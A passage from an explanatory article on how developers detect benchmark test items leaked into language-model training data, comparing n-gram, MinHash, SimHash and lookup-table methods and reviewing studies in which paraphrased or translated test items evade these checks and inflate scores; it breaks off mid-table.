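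A larger K removes most of this background, because 0.002⁴ is tiny. It helps less with pages that share stock wording with the test item. Suppose a million quiz pages, about 1,000 per group, each have a similarity of 0.3 to the item. With K = 8, they add only 0.07 per group, so an exact copy still stands out. But a lightly edited copy with a similarity of 0.59, like text B, adds only about 0.01, which is too little to distinguish from the background.

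Stability therefore seems plausible only for a distinctive test item that somebody posted nearly verbatim as a short page of its own. A developer would hope that most test items are absent from the corpus, and those items have no close neighbour, so their queries are likely to be unstable. A question quoted in a long page has a low Jaccard similarity to that page, so the page won't stand out as a neighbour either.

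Lookups are also slow, because the program has to score every document for every query. For 10,000 test items and 10 billion documents, it has to compute 10¹⁴ scores, as many as the direct comparisons the sketch was supposed to replace.

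## What do developers run today, and what does it find and miss?

The sketches in the previous section help most when the corpus is gone or too large to reread. Developers preparing a model for release usually still have the corpus, and most of the checks they describe are simple searches for matching strings. In early 2026, Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed what nine model releases disclose about decontamination.

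| Release | Disclosed method |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | N-grams of length 13 |
| GPT-4 | Substrings of 50 characters |
| Qwen | N-grams of length 13 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | N-grams of length 13 |
| Llama 3 | Exact matches |
| DeepSeek-R1 | N-grams of length 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 | N-grams of unstated length, and a semantic method without details |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Exact matches, substrings, and n-grams of length 20 |
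| Olmo 3 | N-grams of length 13, then further steps for texts that match |

Every method in the table compares strings or n-grams, except the one for Gemini 2.5, which is unnamed. None of the nine releases reports using MinHash for decontamination. The pipeline for a later model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5, also searches by meaning. The survey covers only what companies disclose, so some may run checks they don't describe. Spiesberger and colleagues add that newer releases often leave out decontamination or refer readers to an older report.

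The entry for Olmo 3 describes a common design, in which a first search that uses little compute selects texts for a more careful comparison. As with LSH, the later steps can discard false matches but can't recover a leak the first search missed.

### The decon tool

The K2-Horizon models, released in November 2026, come with one of the most detailed accounts of such a search. Their developers used decon, an open-source tool from the Allen Institute for AI, which also develops Olmo. According to *K2-Horizon*, the procedure is:

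1. Split each benchmark item into a question, an answer and, if there is one, a passage.
2. Hash the item's n-grams and store them in an inverted index, a lookup table that lists the items containing each n-gram. For questions, the n-grams are runs of eight tokens.
3. Read each training document and look up its runs of eight tokens.
4. When a run matches, extend the match token by token.
5. Score the overlap, giving more weight to rare n-grams and requiring a closer match for short items.
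6. Remove the whole document if the score is 0.85 or higher.

Decon uses runs of five tokens for questions by default. The K2 team chose eight to require a longer overlap, which reduces chance matches but misses any copy with an edit in every run of eight tokens. A document that copies only the question also scores lower than one that copies the whole item, so some question-only leaks may stay below the cutoff.

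The scan covered every data source and 208 benchmarks. The K2 team then removed 88,625 documents from 30 datasets. These documents contained 197,149 matches in total. When the team compiled these figures, it was still removing documents from two other sources, which added 8,462 documents. The dataset with the highest rate had matches in only 0.026% of its documents, so removing whole documents discards little data.

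MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro account for 84.6% of the matches. Some documents contain many items from the same benchmark. For example, 32 documents had 565 matches with a set of questions about causal judgement, or about 18 per document. These documents are probably copies of the dataset rather than pages that quote an example.

About 172,000 of the matches scored 0.95 or higher, so most were nearly exact copies. The count leaves out heavily edited copies, which score below 0.85, so we can't conclude from it that edited copies are rare.

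The K2 team removed matches only for the 18 benchmarks on which it reports results. Matches with other benchmarks stayed in the training data unless the team removed the documents containing them for another reason. Anyone who tests K2-Horizon on a different benchmark should therefore first check the training data for matches with it. The team has released its own training data and pipelines, which makes this check easier than for most models.

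### Why developers may prefer a lookup table to LSH

Reflection, the company behind Beam, uses different methods to find duplicates and test items in its pretraining data, the large general corpus for the first stage of training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a duplicate search that uses MinHash to find candidates and then compares most of them by edit distance, the minimum number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. For test items, Reflection uses the 13-token containment test described earlier.

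Finding duplicates means comparing the corpus with itself, and 10 billion documents form about 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs, too many to search for near copies without LSH or something like it. A search for test items doesn't need LSH, because benchmarks are small enough to put their n-grams in a lookup table.

For a developer who has both the corpus and the benchmark, the table has several advantages:

- It never misses a matching n-gram by chance, whereas LSH can miss a similar pair even when it is well above the cutoff.
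- Text around a quoted question doesn't weaken the match.
- Each match identifies the test item and the document, so a person can inspect it.
- It requires one hash per n-gram, while the standard way of computing a MinHash signature updates every one of its 100 or so values for each n-gram.

The main disadvantage is that each new benchmark requires another pass over the corpus. A hundred machines as fast as the workstation in the previous section can do this within hours, so a company that trains large models gains little from searching without the text.

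### MinHash in Beam's post-training

The November 2026 Beam report describes using MinHash for decontamination only in post-training, when the developer trains the model on selected tasks and example conversations. Reflection keeps a shared collection of already registered samples, including evaluation items, and checks each new training sample against it. It represents each sample as the set of all its seven-character runs, uses MinHash and LSH to find likely matches, then computes the exact Jaccard similarity of each match. A pair counts as duplicates at a similarity of 0.95 or above, or 0.80 or above if either sample belongs to an evaluation.

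A 300-character question has 294 overlapping runs of seven characters. Replacing one five-letter word with another changes up to 11 of them, which can lower the Jaccard similarity to 283/305, or 0.93. Two training tasks that differ by one such word can therefore both stay in the data. The check against test items still catches a copy with two such words changed (0.86) but narrowly misses one with three (0.798).

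Whole-sample comparison makes more sense here than on web pages, because a training task is often about as long as a test item, but even a little extra text can hide a match. Suppose a training sample adds 74 characters of instructions, about the length of "Solve the following problem step by step and put your final answer in a box." If the original question has 300 characters, the similarity falls to 294/368, just under 0.80.

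The Beam report says that LSH may miss some pairs above the cutoff. It also says that paraphrases, translations and short questions inside much longer documents can have low Jaccard similarity, and calls the method "a practical but imperfect control". Reflection also excludes software-engineering tasks that have the same identity as a held-out evaluation task or a matching code change, a check that doesn't depend on the wording of the question.

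### Documents and test items are different units

Some scans report the share of training documents that contain a test item, and others report the share of test items that occur somewhere in the corpus. If one document in a corpus of 62 million contains an entire test set, the first rate is 0.0000016% and the second is 100%.

Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026), in *FLUX*, ran decon on about 62 million web documents and nine multiple-choice benchmarks. They found matches in 243 documents, or about four per million, and called the rate negligible. But those documents matched 517 test items, 322 of them from MMLU. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so if all 322 come from the test set, they make up 2.3% of it, nearly 6,000 times the document rate. The share of test items matched is more useful for judging a benchmark score than the share of documents, though the number of copies of each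 item also matters.

Xu and colleagues used their search engine, Infini-gram mini, to check 24 benchmarks for contamination. An item counts as dirty if at least 80% of its 50-character strings appear in the corpus. The table shows the percentage of dirty items for nine of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | The Pile (to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | Web crawl, January 2025 | Next web crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
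| MMLU (many subjects) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 10.8 | 15.6 | 14.6 | 30.2 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 7.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| SWE-bench (software bugs) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
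| HLE (expert questions) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The highest figure, 40.1% for SQuAD, is weak evidence of a leak because, for reading tests, Xu and colleagues searched for the passage rather than the questions. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so they would be on the web even if nobody had leaked the benchmark. GPT-3's check had the same problem.

The rates also vary widely between crawls. SQuAD goes from 2.7% to 33.0%, and GSM8K from 5.5% to 0.8%. The most likely explanation is that many of the items are on a few sites that only some crawls include. A clean result for one crawl is therefore weak evidence about another, so developers need to scan the text they train on.

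Infini-gram mini can check a new benchmark without another pass over the corpus. Building its 20-terabyte index took 50 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors, and would take 19 hours on 75 such machines. Counting how often a string occurs takes less than half a second for strings of up to ten characters and 8 to 25 seconds for strings of 1,000. Xu and colleagues use the system to run a public bulletin that tracks how much of each benchmark occurs in recent crawls and lets people add new benchmarks.

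### What a small edit does to a short question

All these checks have cutoffs, and very little editing can push a short question below them. The table shows the results of four checks on the baker problem from the first section (text A) and its edited copy (text B), which adds "Puzzle of the week" at the start and ends with "remain" instead of "are left". Words count as tokens, all n-grams have equal weight, and case and punctuation are ignored except in the last row.

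| Check | Overlap between A and B | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Beam, pretraining | 0 of A's 2 runs of 13 tokens | 30% |
| Beam, post-training | Jaccard similarity of 0.62 over runs of 7 characters | 0.80 |
| K2-Horizon | 5 of A's 7 runs of 8 tokens, or 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Infini-gram mini | 0 of A's 4 strings of 50 characters | 80% |

B gets past all four. K2-Horizon's real score could differ somewhat, because it depends on the rarity of the n-grams and the length of the item. Infini-gram mini requires an exact match, including capital letters and punctuation. A has a full stop after "them" where B has a comma, and all four of A's strings include that full stop, so this one change is enough to make A count as clean.

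Longer questions are much easier to detect after a small edit. If someone makes the same change at the end of a 50-word question, 41 of its 43 runs of eight tokens (95%) stay the same. Low contamination rates for benchmarks with short items may therefore be partly due to copies the checks miss.

### Selecting training data that resembles a benchmark

Some pipelines choose training documents because they resemble benchmark questions. FLUX uses two classifiers to decide which documents to keep, and one of them selects for this resemblance. To train it, Gowtham and colleagues embedded about a million web documents and the training questions from the nine benchmarks they later used for evaluation. They then used the 10% of documents closest to any benchmark question as examples of good text.

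Benchmarks publish training questions for developers to use, so this isn't contamination in itself. But test questions usually resemble training questions from the same benchmark, so the classifier would probably favour a page that paraphrases a test item. The decon scan looks for exact and near-exact matches and would miss most such pages. The pipeline may therefore raise the share of semantic duplicates while detecting almost no contamination.

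*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* examines a simpler kind of resemblance, based only on how often each word occurs. It measures the match between a corpus and a benchmark by cross-entropy,

H(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) log P(w)

where Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are the word w, and P(w) is the share in the corpus. A lower value means that the corpus more often uses the words that are common in the benchmark. The researchers ranked the documents in DCLM by their effect on this value for seven benchmarks, kept between 20% and 100% of them, and trained models of 1.34 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens from each selection. Accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose by about 14 percentage points per bit of reduction in cross-entropy. Average accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no such trend.

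Leaked test items could produce this pattern, since a page that quotes a benchmark's questions also contains its words. *The Lexical Imprint* therefore searches four corpora for 13-grams from 12 benchmarks and tests whether removing either the overlapping test items or the documents changes the results of the selection experiments. This audit can test whether verbatim copies explain the gains, but it can't rule out an effect from reworded items, which may keep much of the benchmark's vocabulary without sharing any run of 13 words.

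### Half a test set, word for word

The checks can also miss copies that any of them should catch. For example, Spiesberger and colleagues found that Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained at least 49.5% of the 1,000 logic-grid puzzles in the ZebraLogic benchmark, and at least 70% of those with a grid of four by four or larger. The dataset has about 169,000 prompts, so single copies of all the leaked puzzles would make up only 0.3% of it.

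Olmo 3's score on ZebraLogic was 18% after training on example answers, 28.4% after training on preferences between answers, and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no copies of the puzzles in the preference data, so they attribute the first increase to better reasoning in general. They think the second increase, of 4.5 points, is probably due to the leaked puzzles in the reinforcement learning data, though some of it could also come from the other tasks in that stage. The model can't have learned the answers to all the leaked puzzles, or it would have scored at least 49.5%.

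A logic-grid puzzle is long enough to contain many runs of 13 words, and an exact copy matches all of them. The Olmo team's documented method should therefore have flagged these puzzles if the team had used it to check this dataset against ZebraLogic. The most likely explanation is that the team didn't run that check or that nobody acted on a match, rather than a weakness in n-gram matching. Spiesberger and colleagues came across the copies while using embeddings to search for semantic duplicates.

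Such gaps are easy to create because developers train a modern model on dozens of datasets and add new ones until late in the process. Reflection's shared collection reduces the risk for Beam by putting all incoming post-training samples through one check. Developers can also test their coverage by planting a known test item in each dataset and seeing whether the scan reports it.

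## How does a paraphrase slip past these sketches?

Planting a test item shows whether a scan covers a dataset, but it tests the scan only on exact wording. *K2-Horizon* states that its team's eight-token scan will not find paraphrased or translated benchmark items. MinHash and Bloom filters have the same weakness. For example, the paraphrase of the baker problem in the first section shares no shingles with the original, so these methods have nothing to match.

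### How quickly shingles disappear

Suppose somebody rewrites a long text by replacing each word with probability p, independently of the others, and the new words never recreate an old shingle. We can then work out the Jaccard similarity of the two versions:

1. A shingle of n words survives only if all n words do, which happens with probability s = (1 − p)^n.
2. If the text has N distinct shingles, about sN of them survive, and the two versions share these.
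3. Each version has N shingles, so together they have 2N − sN distinct ones.
4. The similarity is therefore J = sN/(2N − sN) = s/(2 − s).

*Mash* (Ondov, Treangen and colleagues, 2016) uses nearly the same relation to compare genomes, with DNA letters in place of words. It inverts the relation to estimate the mutation rate between two genomes from the Jaccard similarity of their MinHash sketches.

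The table applies the formula to five-word shingles and 14 bands of eight MinHash values.

| Words replaced | Shingles that survive | Jaccard similarity | Chance of becoming a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 0.82 | 97% |
| 5% | 77% | 0.63 | 30% |
| 10% | 59% | 0.42 | 1% |
| 20% | 33% | 0.20 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 30% | 17% | 0.09 | 7 in 100 million |

The chance of detecting a paraphrase falls steeply as more words change, because a shingle matches only if all five of its words are unchanged, and a band matches only if all eight of its values match. Under heavy rewriting, the chance therefore shrinks roughly with the 40th power (5 × 8) of the share of words kept.

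These figures are for long texts, where the share of replaced words stays close to p. In a 50-word question, that share varies randomly, and some copies have only one or two changed words. This raises MinHash's average chance of detecting a copy to about 10% at p = 0.1, but only about 0.3% at p = 0.2.

A Jaccard cutoff of 0.8 on five-word shingles allows one changed word in 43 (p = 0.023). K2-Horizon's cutoff of 0.85 on runs of eight tokens allows about one in 50, if we treat each word as one token and weight all runs equally. Beam's rule for pretraining data, which requires only 30% of an item's 13-token runs to match, allows about one in 11.

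A rule that flags any shared run of 13 words, as GPT-3's did, tolerates more rewording. If we replace 20% of the words in a 50-word question at random, at least one 13-word run survives 41% of the time. But this depends on the changes falling unevenly, since three changes spaced 13 words apart are enough to break every such run.

### A paraphrase of a real test item

When people and language models paraphrase, they change something in nearly every phrase and move clauses around, rather than replacing words at random. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* gives an example from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The original begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day", and the paraphrase begins "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". Both continue with how many eggs Janet eats, bakes with and sells.

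The paraphrase keeps 24 of the original's 38 distinct words, or 63%, but none of its 48 five-word shingles. If the lost words had fallen at random, about 10% of the shingles, or roughly five, would have survived. The longest runs that the two versions share have four words, such as "muffins for her friends". Their Jaccard similarity is therefore 0, and no choice of bands can make them a candidate pair.

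A paraphrase keeps more of the single words than of the longer shingles. If we treat each word as a shingle, the two versions have a Jaccard similarity of 24/55, or 0.44, and a cosine similarity of 0.61.

### Why looser settings flood the search

SimHash often uses single words as its features, which makes it less sensitive to rewriting. If a text's words are all different and count equally, replacing a share p of them lowers the cosine similarity to 1 − p. At p = 0.2, the cosine is 0.8, the angle is about 37 degrees, and about 13 of 64 bits should differ. Manku and colleagues' limit of three differing bits would catch about one such copy in 2,700.

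Raising the limit to 16 bits would catch about 85% of these copies. But two texts with no words in common fall within 16 bits about four times in 100,000, so a corpus of 10 billion documents would produce nearly 400,000 false matches per question. Most English texts do share words such as "the" and "how", and if the typical cosine between unrelated texts were 0.3, there would be more than 70 million false matches per question.

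Loosening MinHash has the same effect. Dividing 112 values into 56 bands of two would catch 89% of pairs with a Jaccard similarity of 0.2. But if unrelated documents have a similarity of 0.01 to the question, about 56 million of them would also become candidates.

An exact check can usually remove false candidates, but to catch paraphrases it would need a cutoff of 0.2 or lower, and many unrelated texts are more similar than that. The earlier question about a renewable resource and the one about a mammal have a Jaccard similarity of 5/8, or 0.63, because they share the stem "Which of the following is an example of a". The two versions of Janet's problem have a similarity of 0, so no cutoff on this measure would accept the paraphrase and reject the mammal question.

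Shorter shingles also produce more chance matches. Ondov and colleagues calculate that a given run of 16 DNA letters has a 50% chance of occurring in a random genome of three billion letters, so they advise using the shortest run that avoids chance matches. The problem is worse in language because some phrases are very common. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a filter that uses runs of 8 to 13 words and skips any run that occurs more than 10,000 times in the corpus. The researchers inspected the runs and found that those occurring more than about 300 times were mostly common phrases.

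### Training on a rephrased test

*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination* (2023) was the first well-known demonstration that undetected paraphrases affect benchmark scores. A language model rephrased every item in a test set, and whenever a contamination check flagged the result, it wrote another version. Models trained on the rephrased test were then evaluated on the original.

| Model and benchmark | Score before | After training on the rephrased test | After training on the test itself |
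|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, MMLU | 54.8 | 85.9 | 100 |
| Llama 2 13B, GSM8K | 28.7 | 95.3 | 100 |
| CodeLlama 13B, HumanEval | 36.0 | 81.1 | 100 |

These small models matched or beat GPT-4, then the leading model. When the researchers mixed rephrased items with unrelated ones, a search for matching ten-word sequences found none of the rephrased items.

The experiment shows what is possible but gives little evidence of what usually happens. The search found nothing because the procedure kept only paraphrases that a check had missed. The models also trained only on the rephrased test, for 16 passes in the case of MMLU, whereas a stray paraphrase in a real corpus is one text among billions.

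The researchers also found paraphrases in real data. CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 examples that an OpenAI model generated, contained rephrased versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 programming problems. The MATH benchmark's training set contained rephrased versions of 79 of its test problems. For example, one test problem asks how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and a training problem asks how many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11.

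### What standard filters remove

Spiesberger and colleagues tested the filters on duplicates already in Olmo 3's training data, rather than on ones written to evade the filters. They used embeddings to find texts close in meaning to test items, and language models to judge which were semantic duplicates. This gave 1,150 confirmed pairs for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and more for MBPP, the short Python exercises. They then reproduced published decontamination methods and counted how many pairs each would remove.

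| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: shared string of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3: shared run of 13 words | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3: full pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash at a Jaccard similarity of 0.8, plus 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

For CodeForces, 0.09% is one pair out of 1,150. The combined figure for MBPP also includes two methods designed for code, which removed about 0.2% each.

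### Did an earlier filter remove the easy copies?

Low rates would be inevitable if the Olmo team had already removed every copy that an n-gram search can find. According to *Olmo 3*, the team mainly filtered the data for midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and post-training, and the long documents added afterwards. It searched both for items from its evaluation benchmarks.

Such a filter can't explain the CodeForces figures. When Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced the Olmo pipeline, it still removed 67 of the 1,150 pairs, so those pairs had never been through it. For MBPP, which the Olmo team did use for evaluation, earlier filtering may explain part of the low rate. But Spiesberger and colleagues also found MBPP duplicates in the general pretraining data, which was not the main focus of the Olmo team's filtering.

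Item length probably matters more for MBPP. One exercise, "Write a function to find the volume of a sphere", has only ten words, so it can't contain a 13-word run.

### Most of the pairs are not paraphrases

Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort the CodeForces pairs and a sample of 1,200 MBPP pairs by the form of duplication.

| Form of duplication | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
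| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Same task in another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Same problem in another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Complementary problem with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem that covers the test item | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

The last row is the largest for both benchmarks, and we shouldn't expect any comparison of wording to find these pairs. One MBPP problem is to find the maximum difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any substring of a binary string. Its supposed duplicate is to find the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. A standard method solves both, but to use it on the first, you have to notice that each 0 can count as +1 and each 1 as −1, a step that is missing from the training text.

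Whether this is contamination depends on the definition. Spiesberger and colleagues relaxed their definition for CodeForces, telling the judges that it was enough for the training problem to supply "significant algorithmic insight" for a major part of the test problem. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, go further and also worry about solution fragments and discussions. But one could argue that a programming test should reward solving a new problem with a known algorithm.

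A GSM8K test item about Emil's age has a counterpart in the training set about Diane's, with the same relationships but different numbers. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination* treats it as an open question whether pairs that differ only in names and numbers count as contamination.

A narrow definition might count only the first four rows of the table, which cover copies of the same problem in other words or another language. That leaves about 312 CodeForces pairs. If every pair that the filters removed were among them, GPT-4's method would have found 24% and all methods together 40%, so these figures are upper limits. MinHash would have found at most one pair, or 0.3%. For MBPP, all methods together would have found about 2%. N-gram searches look considerably better on CodeForces under the narrow definition, but MinHash does badly under either definition.

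The filters even missed copies that were nearly word for word. CodeForces had about 176 of these, and all the methods together removed only 125 pairs of any kind, so they missed at least 51. One reason may be that the two texts differ in length, which lowers their Jaccard similarity. Some training texts contain only part of the test item, and others follow it with a long solution.

Some of the confirmed pairs may also be wrong. With 468 problems, five datasets and 100 matches sampled from each, the judges considered up to 234,000 CodeForces pairs. If they wrongly accepted just 0.1% of the non-duplicates, about 230 of the 1,150 confirmed pairs would be false, and a filter would be right not to flag them. Spiesberger and colleagues checked the first judge by hand and found no errors on unrelated CodeForces pairs, but they checked only 23. A second judge reviewed the pairs the first accepted,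 which should have removed some of the mistakes.

### Do the misses raise scores?

At least one semantic duplicate turned up for every MBPP exercise and 76% of the CodeForces problems. To see how much this could matter, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves.

The effect was largest on MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries that a language model wrote from logical outlines. The semantic duplicates were new stories generated from the same outlines or from outlines with irrelevant parts changed. Training on duplicates of half the items raised accuracy on the other half from 66% to between 86% and 88%, about as much as training on exact copies did. Training on texts that were merely similar to MuSR items barely changed the score.

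Some of this gain came from the worked solutions in the training examples, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. When a weaker model wrote the solutions, training on exact copies raised accuracy by about 16 points instead of 21.

After training on exact copies of half the test items, the model scored 87.9% on that half and 87.3% on the other. Because scores rose on both halves, a comparison of clean and dirty test items like the one for GPT-3 would have missed the effect.

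The results on two other benchmarks were mixed:

- On ZebraLogic, the logic-grid puzzles, semantic duplicates changed accuracy by at most about two points in most versions. The most heavily altered duplicates lowered it from 36.9% to about 28%. This test is hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half the puzzles.
- On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen half from 46.4% to 53.6%, while exact copies raised it only to 48.8%. Semantic duplicates also raised the score on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%. This looks more like an improvement in programming than knowledge of one particular test.

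### Duplicates at a realistic rate

Those models trained almost entirely on duplicates. For a more realistic test, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how common duplicates are in practice. About 40% of the sampled MBPP matches in the top 0.1% by embedding similarity were duplicates, so about four in 10,000 training texts duplicate any given exercise.

They then trained three models on either 10,000 ordinary examples or the same set with 500 replaced by MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries. The table shows accuracy on the other 125 mysteries after ten passes through the data.

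| Model | Before training | Ordinary examples only | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 49.8% | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2% | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Training on semantic duplicates added 10 to 11 points on mysteries that had no duplicates in the training data. All three differences are statistically significant, though the evidence is weakest for Olmo (p = 0.037). After five passes, the two Olmo models scored about the same. Part of the later gap came from a drop in the score of the model trained only on ordinary examples, from 57.4% to 51.0%.

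In the experiment, MuSR duplicates made up 5% of the training data. That rate is realistic for MBPP, because simple Python exercises are common on the web, but not for MuSR, because Spiesberger and colleagues found no natural duplicates of it in the data they searched. CodeForces problems averaged only two or three confirmed duplicates each. The experiment shows that duplicates at this density can raise scores, but not that they have raised any published MuSR score.

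Even verbatim leaks don't always raise a model's score. The Olmo team trained one model on its filtered midtraining data and another on the unfiltered version, which contained all of GSM8K. The model trained on filtered data scored higher on GSM8K. The team attributes this to the leaked questions being in a different format from the test, an explanation it takes from the developers of another model. Braun notes that earlier research also found that a model can memorise a test item without using it to answer.

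Training on a paraphrase may be even less certain to help a model answer the original question, because a model that has learned to answer one wording can still fail on another. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on questions and carefully checked paraphrases of them. Average accuracy typically changed by five points or less, but for up to 23% of questions, a model's answer to the original wording differed from its most common answer across the paraphrases.

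The misses can matter, but how much they affect published scores is unknown. Spiesberger and colleagues point out that their method trains only a small set of added weights, and that duplicates may behave differently in a full pretraining run. Olmo 3 also scored close to chance on their control for MuSR, a set of detective puzzles, so the control can't show whether the model had become better at such puzzles in general.

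They also expect they undercounted duplicates, partly because they searched only 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data. The duplicate rate could be even higher in the corpora of companies that use language models to rephrase web pages on a large scale.

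## How does translation slip past them?

A translation replaces nearly every word, so it leaves even fewer shingles intact than a paraphrase. The French version of the baker problem in the first section doesn't share a single word with the English one. Here is an invented item that gives a search slightly more to work with:

- English: "Marie bakes 240 rolls and packs them in boxes of 16. How many boxes does she fill?"
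- French: "Marie cuit 240 petits pains et les range dans des boîtes de 16. Combien de boîtes remplit-elle ?"

The English text has 15 three-word shingles and the French has 16, with none in common. They also share no run of seven characters, so Beam's post-training check would find nothing. Of the 29 distinct words in the two texts, only "Marie", "240" and "16" occur in both. If we treat each word as a shingle, the Jaccard similarity is 3/29, or 0.10.

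### Why projecting word counts fails too

Random indexing gives each word a random index vector that depends only on its spelling, so the vectors for "boxes" and "boîtes" are as unrelated as those for "boxes" and "giraffe". The projection roughly preserves the cosine between the two texts' word counts, which is 3/(√19 × √22), or 0.15. With vectors of 10,000 numbers, the estimate will typically be within 0.01 of that, and longer vectors would only make it more precise, not higher. A 64-bit SimHash fingerprint can't distinguish such a low cosine from zero.

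Random indexing could link the two languages if it had translated texts to learn from. In Kanerva and colleagues' original version, each text has an index vector, and each word is represented by the sum of the index vectors of the texts it appears in. If a program gave every English text and its French translation the same index vector, "boxes" and "boîtes" would have similar sums. But this requires a large collection of translations, whereas the sketches described so far need no training data.

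### Can a search use what survives?

Numbers and names are weak evidence by themselves. Suppose 1% of web pages contain "240", 10% contain "16" and 0.1% contain "Marie". If these were independent, about 10,000 of 10 billion pages would contain all three. In an Arabic or Greek translation, the name would be in another script, and matching on the numbers alone would return about 10 million pages.

Translation can also change numbers. "Forty" becomes "quarante" in French, and many languages swap the decimal point and the comma. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) describes an answer checker that read the Greek "17.500" (17,500 in English) as 17.5. A model wrote six answers with Greek thousands separators, and the checker marked five of them wrong, though they were correct. A search for test items would need to convert number formats before matching.

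Formulas are much better evidence because they are long and translators usually leave them alone. The developers of the multilingual model in *Apertus* (2025) used them to find translated benchmark problems:

1. Look for any run of eight tokens that a training prompt shares with a benchmark prompt.
2. If there is one, find all the stretches that the two prompts share, and ignore those shorter than five tokens.
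3. Remove the training sample if the remaining stretches add up to more than half the length of the benchmark prompt.

This method found hundreds of translated problems. In one, the instruction to simplify a fraction was in English in the training data and in Urdu in the benchmark. The fraction contains three square roots and takes about 20 tokens to write, and the overlap was 0.62 of the prompt. The method would miss the problem about Marie because its longest shared run is one word.

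*Apertus* states that hash-based methods can't detect such cases. That is true when MinHash compares whole problems using a high cutoff, but a table of hashed eight-token runs would find the fraction just as well. The table would also often find a translated programming exercise if the page includes the solution, because translators tend to change the description and comments but not the code.

### Training on translated tests

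Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* that training a model on translated test items can raise its scores on the English originals. They translated three benchmarks into Chinese, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. For each benchmark and language, they trained a separate copy of each of two models until it had largely memorised the translations. The table shows accuracy on the English tests.

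| Model and benchmark | Before | After training on a translation (lowest to highest) | After training on the English test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 63.8 | 65.3 to 80.6 | 98.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, ARC-Challenge | 60.8 | 46.2 to 79.9 | 91.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, MathQA | 42.0 | 81.7 to 95.1 | 97.8 |
| Qwen1.5 7B, MMLU | 60.1 | 62.0 to 77.5 | 97.9 |
| Qwen1.5 7B, ARC-Challenge | 64.2 | 52.6 to 84.0 | 97.0 |
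| Qwen1.5 7B, MathQA | 39.0 | 77.0 to 90.4 | 95.6 |

All 28 models trained on translations of MMLU or MathQA improved, but seven of the 14 trained on translations of ARC-Challenge got worse. Yao and colleagues suspect that poor translations caused the declines. The gains were largest on MathQA, a set of mathematics word problems, possibly because its numbers stay the same in every language and could prompt the model to produce the memorised answer.

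Translations into the four European languages raised accuracy on MMLU by 14 points on average, and translations into the three Asian languages raised it by four. Yao and colleagues suggest that the European languages share more word pieces with English or have more similar concepts. Llama 3 8B also did the translating, so worse translations into the Asian languages could explain part of the gap.

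They then applied three tests that look for signs of memorisation in the model itself. The shuffled-order test from the first section flagged one of the 42 models trained on translations, when chance alone would flag about two. But it also missed four of the six models trained directly on the English tests. The second, in which the model fills in a hidden answer option, couldn't reliably identify even those six. Only the third, which checks whether the model reproduces the answer options word for word, caught the English leaks and missed the translated ones. The experiment therefore shows that training on translations can raise scores, but only the third test gives clear evidence that translation hid the leak.

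### Rising doses of Arabic

In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four models on English training questions plus 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of a benchmark's test items in Arabic, then tested them in English. The benchmarks were MMLU and XQuAD, a reading test in which the model extracts the answer from a passage. Scores are out of 100 and measure accuracy for MMLU and word overlap with the correct answer for XQuAD.

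| Model and benchmark | 0% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 57.7 | 58.0 | 60.0 | 69.0 |
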